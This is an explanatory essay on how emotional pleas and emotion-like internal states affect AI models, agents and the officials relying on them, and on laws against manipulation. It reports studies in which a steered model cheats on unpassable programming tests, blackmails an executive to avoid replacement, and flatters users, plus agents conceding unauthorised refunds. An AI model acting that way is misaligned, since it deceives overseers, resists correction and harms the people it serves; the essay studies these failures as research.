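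The forged visa case would be a good way to separate these explanations. Researchers could ask the same model whether the father forged an identification card, how blameworthy he is on a seven-point scale, and what his sentence should be. Some versions of the case would describe his daughter's illness plainly, and others would give the same facts in desperate language. Neither the illness nor the language should affect whether a visa counts as an identification card. The illness can properly reduce the sentence, but desperate language should not reduce it further. Ignoring the illness when choosing the sentence would also be a mistake.

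## Emotional pressure on AI agents and on the people who rely on them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps. It can send a message, receive an angry reply and act again, so anyone who wants to sway it gets several chances, whereas a model that gives a verdict has finished once it answers. Concessions also matter more with an agent, because it may already have paid a refund or deleted a file, while a chatbot that gives in to an upset user can correct itself in its next reply.

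If each plea had a 2% chance of winning an improper concession, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

In a real conversation, though, the attempts are not independent, because a model that resists once will usually go on resisting. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports an experiment in which a user pushed eight models three times to adopt a particular answer. In 2,453 conversations, the model had adopted it by the end. It first did so after the first push in 84% of these, after the second in 9% and after the third in 7%. If every push had been equally effective, each would have accounted for about a third.

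People sometimes use emotional pleas to try to overturn an AI model's refusals, but in this experiment emotional pressure worked no better than repetition. Models adopted the user's answer 13.2% of the time when the user pushed emotionally and 15.0% when the user simply repeated it. In conversations where the user's mood changed, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had dropped more than half of their earlier concessions by the last turn. An agent that had already acted on those concessions might have been unable to undo its actions.

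The user in these conversations kept pushing for the same thing. With an agent, a person can ask for something bigger each time.

### An agent that had done something wrong

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing six AI agents, often by trying to break them. The agents had their own email accounts and files, and they talked to people on the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of the six complained to Ash in a shared channel and said they were extremely upset.

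The complaint was fair, and Ash at first responded proportionately, apologising and offering to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and every later offer as inadequate. Ash deleted all the researchers' names and details from its memory files, then agreed to leave the server. It also stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. But it refused to delete its entire memory file, even when the researcher made forgiveness conditional on doing so. After more than an hour, Ash's owner told it that it could stay, and it immediately agreed.

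Removing the name from the public post would have dealt with most of the harm. The later concessions did little more for the researcher, and some made Ash useless to everyone else. Shapira and colleagues think that Ash confused making amends with obeying, because developers train models to be helpful and to respond to distress. In another of their cases, agents recognised a manipulation attempt and refused to cooperate. This was harder for Ash because the accusation against it was true. People in bargaining experiments took similar advantage of opponents who seemed to feel guilty.

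Ash might have given in even without the appeals to guilt, however, because agents in the study carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, including requests with no emotional content. Ash also had technical problems. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it had no way to mute anyone and replied whenever somebody new wrote to it. It said its record of the names was gone when they were still in the current conversation, so the researcher could accuse it of lying, which added to the pressure.

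The researchers did not try to estimate how often agents fail like this, and one conversation can show only that such a failure is possible. To find out what the emotion contributed, they would have to make the same demands of many copies of the agent, with and without the distress, and with true and false accusations.

Businesses face a more ordinary version of the problem when they use agents for customer service. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) cites research in which users pressured agents into giving unauthorised refunds. It also points out that if a test counted only these failures, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. Its own study therefore also counts how often agents wrongly refuse customers who have proved their identity. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests agents that must follow a written company policy while a simulated customer expresses an assigned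 emotion in every message. A good agent in such a test would give a furious customer exactly the refund that the policy allows.

### Angry buyers

Agents can also put on emotions, for example when they bargain on somebody's behalf. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had AI buyers and sellers negotiate over 350 real products, from groceries to houses. The instructions gave each agent one of five emotions or none. The researchers used five models, all fairly old by now, and the buyer and seller in each negotiation were always the same model.

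| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average discount in those deals | Seller's average concession per round, relative to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 4.5% |

Sellers lowered their prices fastest for angry buyers, but those buyers rejected the offer in 87% of negotiations and almost never bought anything. People similarly tend to concede more to an angry opponent but settle fewer disputes when anger rises.

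The resemblance to experiments with people is looser than it looks, because those experiments mostly measure how one side's anger affects the other side. Here the buyer decided whether to accept, so anger mainly changed the behaviour of the agent that was told to be angry. The instructions also told angry agents to respond firmly, but this doesn't seem to explain the results, which were similar when the instructions only named the emotion.

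The concessions are also less impressive than they seem. Negotiations lasted about six rounds on average with angry buyers and almost 14 with happy buyers, so total concessions probably differed much less than concessions per round. In half of all negotiations, the buyer's budget was lower than the seller's costs, so walking away was the right decision, and even a perfect pair of agents would have made a deal only half the time.

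Fearful buyers got the largest discounts, 17.4% on average, but made a deal in only 3.5% of negotiations. Multiplying the two figures gives an average saving of about 0.6% of the price per negotiation, compared with 2.9% for happy buyers. Anyone choosing an agent by the discounts in its completed deals would pick the fearful one, which usually fails to make a deal.

Long, Liu and Xu (2026), in *EmoMAS*, built a system that picks which emotion an AI agent shows in each reply when it negotiates over debts, surgery dates and rescue times. They call this strategic use of emotion the key driver of success, but some of their results show little benefit. When GPT-4o-mini played a debt collector, the main version of the system reached an agreement every time, compared with 90% of the time for an agent without emotional guidance. But the outcomes were almost the same (14.8% and 14.5% on the researchers'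 measure, with wide and overlapping margins of error). In the surgery negotiations, the system reached an agreement slightly less often, 84% of the time instead of 86%. The opponents were also AI models. A human debtor might react much more strongly to a machine's anger or sadness, without knowing that the system had chosen it to get the debt paid.

### Emotion vectors

Researchers can instruct a model to be angry, which changes the text it reads, or they can directly change emotion-related activity inside it, much as Kirk and colleagues did to make chatbots warmer or colder. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used the second method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

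As a model processes text, its internal activity at each point is a long list of numbers. An *emotion vector* is a direction in that activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. To find these vectors, the researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write short stories about a character who felt each emotion, without using the word itself. They then recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories and calculated, for example:

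"desperate" vector = average activity for stories about desperation − average activity across all the emotions

Finally, the researchers removed patterns that also varied a lot in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors seem to reflect meaning and not just vocabulary. In one test, a user mentioned taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the researchers raised the dose towards a life-threatening level and kept the rest of the message the same, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell.

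To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted them while the model was working, which they call steering. They gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from desperation and about 70% when strongly steered towards it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. Claude cheated about 65% of the time when the researchers suppressed it and about 10% when they strengthened it. In one task, the steered model had to add up long lists of numbers very quickly. It checked a few numbers for a regular pattern and used a shortcut formula, which passed the tests but would give wrong answers for many other lists.

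Strengthening any of the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors also made Claude more sycophantic, while weakening them made it harsher. When a user claimed to make paintings that predicted disasters, Claude normally suggested, politely, that these were coincidences, but with the "loving" vector strengthened it called the paintings "a profound gift". Since strengthening the "calm" vector reduced cheating but increased flattery, developers cannot fix both problems by making a model calmer.

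In another test, Claude played an email assistant that learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of trials without steering and in 72% with moderate steering towards desperation. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), notes that the test used an early version of the model and that the released version rarely behaves this way. Other models have similar vectors. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of all nine small models tested.

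None of this shows that Claude feels desperate. The researchers found the vectors in stories about invented characters, and the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant or anybody else in the text. A novelist can work out what a desperate character would do next without being desperate, and a model that plays an assistant may use its knowledge of desperate people in much the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble an emotional person's, and they take no position on whether the model experiences anything. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) examines the vectors as one of three candidates for "functional valence", states that play something like the role of feeling good or bad and could do so without anyone feeling them.

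The experiments also don't show that a desperate plea from a user would have the same effect as steering. Steering puts the pattern directly into the model's activity, at a strength the researchers choose, whereas a plea is text that the model first has to interpret. Claude also seems to represent the user's emotion separately from the emotion of its own reply. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express, such as a message from a user who had been fired without warning. The emotional activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with the activity just before the reply. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector became more active as the reply approached.

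A user's desperation may therefore be more likely to produce a caring reply than a desperate one. That could still be a problem because strengthening the "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and models trained to be warm agreed more often with sad users' false beliefs. But nobody has shown that an ordinary plea activates the vector strongly enough to change a decision. Researchers could test this by holding the vector at its usual level and checking whether a plea that had changed the model's decision still does.

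A hopeless task could be a greater danger for an agent than a user's emotional appeal. In one programming transcript, where no user had pleaded with Claude, activity along the "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed and dropped after a cheating solution passed the tests. Supervisors may also miss the problem, because the model sometimes cheated when steered towards desperation while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors as a warning sign.

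### From a plea to an official's desk

In many decisions about people, AI only prepares the material and an official decides. Britain's Home Office uses two such tools for asylum claims, both built on GPT-4o. One summarises interviews with asylum seekers, and the other searches for and summarises policy information about their countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says that officials spend a lot of time analysing interview transcripts and that the tools should speed this up.

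A man might tell an interviewer, in tears, "They took my brother while my mother held on to his coat." The emotion his statement conveys could change at every step between the interview and the decision.

| Step | How emotion could be added | How emotion could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | A chatbot makes a plain account more distressing. | A chatbot makes a desperate account sound formal. |
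| Interview transcript | The interviewer notes that he cried. | The transcript leaves out his tears, silences and tone of voice. |
| AI summary | The summary calls his account "harrowing" or "evasive". | The summary says only that soldiers detained his brother. |
| Score, if an agency uses one | Distressed wording raises his rating. | The official sees a number and none of his words. |
| Decision | The official reacts to the wording of the summary. | The official never opens the full transcript. |

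A summary that removes emotion can also remove facts. If it leaves out the mother, the official may not think to compare the man's account with hers. But removing emotion can also make a decision fairer, because the official can't doubt the man for seeming too calm if the summary doesn't describe his manner.

The Home Office tool writes summaries, but a score could hide the influence of emotion even better. Suppose two tenants with identical incomes and debts apply for a hardship payment, and an AI system rates their need out of 100. The tenant who wrote a desperate letter gets 64, the one who wrote a plain letter gets 57, and the cut-off is 60. An official who read both letters could discount the desperate tone, but one who sees only the scores has no reason to suspect that tone made the difference.

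The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the civil servants who reviewed high-risk claims were not told why the system had scored those claims highly. The known problem in this case was discrimination, partly by nationality, rather than emotional wording.

More is known about the accuracy of the asylum summaries than about their emotional tone. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before officials used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Of the users who received the rest, 23% were not fully confident in them. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case. Officials will lose some of that time if they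 have to check the summaries against the transcripts themselves.

The Home Office began rolling out the summary tool to caseworkers in April 2026. According to Government Transformation's *Second AI tool for asylum caseworkers to be rolled out this month*, the minister responsible, Alex Norris, said that AI "does not make decisions on Asylum applications". Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that both tools write new text and can therefore leave out facts that matter to a claim. Open Rights Group, the campaign organisation where Alsherif works, reports that the Home Office will not tell applicants about the use of AI in their cases, so applicants may be unable to point out what a summary has left out.

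The value of Norris's assurance depends on how much officials rely on the summaries. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes a flight simulation in which people used a usually reliable automated aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it. An official could similarly overlook the mother if the summary omits her.

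But people do not always defer to machines. In three Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no evidence that participants, including civil servants, followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that after Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions, they often overruled its recommendation and drifted back towards their old habits. An official who reads only a summary would find it harder to disagree than these judges did, however, because the official has nothing to compare the summary with.

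Some courts use language models too. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023, lists summarising text as a potentially useful task for AI and warns judges to check the result. That year, a Colombian judge quoted ChatGPT in a ruling about the costs of an autistic child's treatment. He had asked it a legal question, so the AI was not swayed by a plea.

None of these examples is a documented case of emotional steering, in which the wording of a plea changes an AI system's summary or score and, through it, an official's decision. Such a case would be hard to spot, because the official may see only the summary and the applicant may not know that the summary exists. The Home Office could test for emotional steering by writing two transcripts with the same facts, one plain and one desperate, running each through the tool many times and giving the summaries to officials at random.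 If decisions differed between the two transcripts, comparing the summaries would help to show whether officials had reacted to emotional wording or to a fact that one set of summaries had left out.

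## Where law separates persuasion from manipulation

Experiments can show that an emotional appeal changed a decision, but not whether the appeal was fair persuasion or manipulation. Roughly, manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about the precise definition, and the choice of definition affects which chatbots a ban on manipulation would cover.

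### Three accounts of manipulation

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot they are going to bed, and it replies, "I'll be lonely if you leave." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) divides most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Literally bypassing reason means changing what people do without their thinking about it at all, as many people imagine subliminal advertising does. The chatbot's reply doesn't do that, because the user reads it and can ignore it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a weaker version, in which manipulation is influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The user can see that the chatbot is asking them to stay, but not whether training favoured this reply because it made conversations longer. So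 whether the reply counts as manipulation depends on how much of the process has to be hidden. A more general problem for this account is that people call guilt trips and nagging manipulative even though they usually notice them.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gives somebody a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. If the chatbot cannot be lonely, its reply is a clear example. Even a user who knows that the chatbot feels nothing may feel guilty about leaving, and the guilt is misplaced because nobody will suffer. Some versions of this account require only that the mental state be faulty, but others require the manipulator to regard it as faulty, and a chatbot may have no view about that.

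The pressure account covers influence that penalizes refusal without amounting to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The chatbot similarly makes leaving unpleasant, and would even if its loneliness were real. But so does a grandmother who truthfully tells her grandson that she will be lonely when he goes home. Her remark gives him a good reason to stay a little longer, and few people would want a law against it.

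The grandmother also knows what she is trying to achieve, whereas a chatbot may have no intentions and its developers may never have planned the reply. Some philosophers conclude that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation partly by carelessness. In his view, a manipulator wants to influence someone but doesn't care whether the method reveals any reason for that person to comply. A company that trained a chatbot to prolong conversations, and never checked how it did so, would nearly fit this definition.

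### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including some that manipulate people. The Commission's original rule on manipulation mentioned only subliminal techniques, which fits the idea that manipulation works by bypassing reason. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. The rule now also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it includes some trickery and some pressure.

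The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, break Article 5(1)(a) into four elements:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
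4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

An authority has to establish all four, along with a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines include systems that learn to manipulate from their training data or by gaming human feedback, which would cover social reward hacking. But a company can avoid the ban if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent serious harm.

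The chatbot that claims to be lonely would probably be legal because of the fourth element. The guidelines give two examples of companion apps. The first uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which can lead to the kind of harm the ban targets, such as suicidal behaviour. The second uses a human-like design and emotional technology to keep people engaged, but falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Either app might say it will be lonely, so a regulator could not tell them apart from that reply alone.

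To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, harm can also build up over time. But the guidelines require a significant effect on individuals in each case, so taking a minute from each of ten million users may not count as significant harm.

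A company is also not responsible for harm from outside causes it could not reasonably foresee. If a user becomes depressed, the company can argue that the cause was a divorce or a lost job it knew nothing about.

The guidelines allow persuasion that appeals to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge for themselves. A charity's chatbot could therefore tell donors about a hungry child. The guidelines treat it as manipulation when an advertiser secretly detects shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Even so, this practice would break Article 5 only if it was likely to cause significant harm.

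### Children, loneliness and other vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority must still show that the system seriously distorted somebody's behaviour, or aimed to, and that significant harm was likely. It doesn't have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that people with these vulnerabilities are less able to protect themselves.

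A case against a chatbot that claims to be lonely is easier to make if the user is fourteen. The European Commission gives the example of a system that simulates human emotions and encourages children to become unhealthily attached to it, which could make them anxious and dependent. The Commission also accepts that harm tolerable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this rule, because anybody can be lonely and loneliness is not a social or economic situation. A lonely adult would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), although critics of companion apps worry most about lonely users.

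### Reading emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f), by contrast, requires no proof of harm. It bans employers and educational institutions from using AI to infer people's emotions from *biometric data*, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. The ban also protects people applying for jobs or courses.

The Act justifies this partly by the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students, and partly by doubts about the science. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so a system may mistake a nervous applicant for a dishonest one. Evidence on jurors who look for remorse suggests that people misread emotions too, but a faulty AI system could repeat the same mistake with every applicant.

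These are some of the distinctions in the guidelines:

| Use of AI | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
| A call centre detects anger in its employees' voices | Yes |
| A call centre detects anger in its customers' voices | No |
| A school infers from students' faces whether they are interested | Yes |
| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | No, because it does not infer an emotion |
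| A system detects that a driver is tired | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| A system infers emotion from the wording of a text | No, because the wording is not biometric data |

The last distinction matters most for language models. A manager could use one to read employees' emails and list the angry ones without breaking this rule, though data protection and employment law might still forbid it.

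The guidelines narrowly interpret the exception for medical and safety reasons. An employer cannot monitor general stress or use AI to look for burnout. It might be allowed to measure anxiety in workers who handle dangerous chemicals, but could not use the results to assess their performance.

### Enforcement

The bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller businesses the limit is the lower of the two, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and anyone can complain to them.

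EU member states had to choose their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's list of national contact points still covered only eight of the 27 in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 yet, so it is unclear how much evidence of harm an authority would require.

European consumer law may be more useful against a manipulative goodbye. It bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices and has no threshold of significant harm. An authority only needs to show that a practice is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on that law, continuing to use a service counts as such a decision.

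### Companion-chatbot laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. At the start of a conversation, operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, though this opening notice need not appear more than once a day. If the conversation continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

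California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. California, too, requires operators to have a procedure for suicidal users. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

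An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Neither state's law directly bans a chatbot from claiming to be lonely.

China's rules for human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred companies from setting "emotional traps" that led users into unreasonable decisions, and from designing services to replace social contact or make people addicted. It also required companies to make it easy to leave an emotional companion, to stop the service promptly when a user asked to go, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Regulators often revise such drafts, so the rules now in force may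 differ.

| Rule | Likely result for "I'll be lonely if you leave" |
|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) | Legal unless significant harm is likely |
| EU, Article 5(1)(b) | As above, but harm is easier to show if the user is a child |
| New York | Legal, with periodic reminders that the companion is not human |
| California | Legal, with a notice if the user might think it is human |
| China's 2025 draft | Probably illegal if it obstructs the user from leaving |

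### Do reminders work?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has also required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the transparency rules as a way to reduce deception and manipulation.

Disclosing that a voice is AI-generated should help people who are wrong about who is speaking, but a criminal who clones somebody's daughter's voice will not obey a law that requires it. Companion-app companies are more likely to obey, but most of their users already know they are talking to a machine.

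The reminders may also come too late. Participants in the trial by OpenAI and MIT used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, so a reminder after three hours would have reached very few of them. A user with short sessions could get a manipulative message every time they say goodbye and never see a reminder.

The notice "You are talking to an AI" also does not tell people whether an AI can be lonely. Participants in the British trial knew they were using a chatbot, yet a month with a warm one made them less sure that it was not conscious. A notice that contradicted the claim of loneliness would address the mistake more directly, but researchers would have to test whether it made people more willing to leave.

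The rules on suicidal users have a better rationale because they require companies to respond to a danger whatever caused it, so nobody has to prove that the chatbot manipulated the user.

### The difficulty of proving harm

Suppose one in 1,000 users of a companion app has a serious mental health crisis in a given month, and manipulative replies raise this to 1.2 in 1,000. With a million users, the replies would cause 200 extra crises a month. But a trial would need more than 400,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Chatbot trials so far have been hundreds of times smaller.

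Even someone who knew the exact risk would find it hard to identify the victims. Of the 1,200 users who had a crisis, 1,000 would have had one anyway, so the chance that the replies caused any particular crisis is one in six. A court that asked whether the replies had probably caused a user's crisis would answer no in every case, even though they had caused 200 of the crises.

Article 5 requires less proof than such a court would, since significant harm only has to be reasonably likely. An authority could rely on evidence about the whole group, especially if it made the company hand over its own data. But the company could reply that a large majority of its users suffer no such harm. The European Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

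### How courts control emotional evidence

American courts have long had a rule that does not depend on proving harm afterwards. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the source of the test for gruesome photographs, lets judges exclude any relevant evidence if unfair prejudice substantially outweighs what it proves. The drafting committee explained that prejudice is unfair when it tends to make people decide on an improper basis, "commonly, though not necessarily, an emotional one".

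Upsetting evidence can be admissible if it adds enough to the proof, which judges can estimate by checking whether less emotional evidence would prove the same point. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a man accused of possessing a gun as a convicted felon offered to admit that he had a previous conviction. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted this instead of letting the jury hear that the conviction was for an assault causing serious injury. But the Court also said that prosecutors may usually tell the full story of a crime, because a series of dry admissions may not convey its significance.

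Judges could apply the same comparison to AI-made material. An animation of a stabbing might help jurors understand the angle of a wound, but a terrified expression on the victim's face would prove nothing if no witness had seen it, so a judge could allow the animation with a blank face. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a state judge excluded a phone video that the defence in a murder case had enhanced with AI. He found that the method was not generally accepted as reliable and that the video could confuse the jury. His objection was to invented visual detail, but invented emotion raises a similar problem.

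Rule 403 generally does not apply at sentencing, so it would not have kept out a video like the Pelkey family's if a federal judge had been choosing the sentence. Victim impact statements in death penalty cases are subject to other controls, including the protection against fundamentally unfair trials, which *Payne* left in place. Federal death penalty law also has its own version of the rule, which lets a judge exclude information when the danger of unfair prejudice outweighs its value, whereas Rule 403 requires the danger to substantially outweigh it.

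The evidence supports excluding prejudicial material before jurors see it, because instructions to disregard it afterwards often fail. But a judge has to look at the material to exclude it, and judges also have trouble ignoring what they have seen. This is a bigger problem when the same judge decides the case than when a jury does.

### Would a broader ban be better?

Lawmakers could drop the requirement of significant harm and ban AI systems from using emotion to change what people do. Such a ban would cover the lonely chatbot, but also a charity's appeal or a health service's vivid warning about smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to treating all non-rational influence as manipulation, since asking someone to imagine how their victim feels is an ordinary part of moral argument.

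A broad ban could also remove emotional support that people want. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots in 2025, warning that it could unintentionally ban minors from using them entirely. US companies can also argue that the constitutional right to free speech covers what their chatbots write. A federal judge declined to accept this argument in May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so the case did not resolve the question.

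A narrower rule could ban particular tactics at particular moments. Julian De Freitas told Karpas that regulators may want to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable. A rule against claims of loneliness would be easy to write and would not affect most emotional conversation. But it would not cover the hint about "one more thing", which kept people in the farewell study chatting longer and may contain no false statement.

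A rule like the one in China's draft avoids this problem by protecting the user's ability to leave instead of listing forbidden sentences. Once a user clearly says goodbye, the companion would have to let them go. It could still be warm, and a user who wanted a clingy character could turn the protection off. Regulators could test compliance by sending thousands of goodbyes and reading the replies, without proving that anyone became ill.

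Even this rule would need an exception. If a user writes "goodbye" after describing a plan to kill themselves, a chatbot should try to keep them talking until a person can help. It might ask them to wait or remind them of a sister who would miss them, and the rule would otherwise forbid this kind of emotional pressure.
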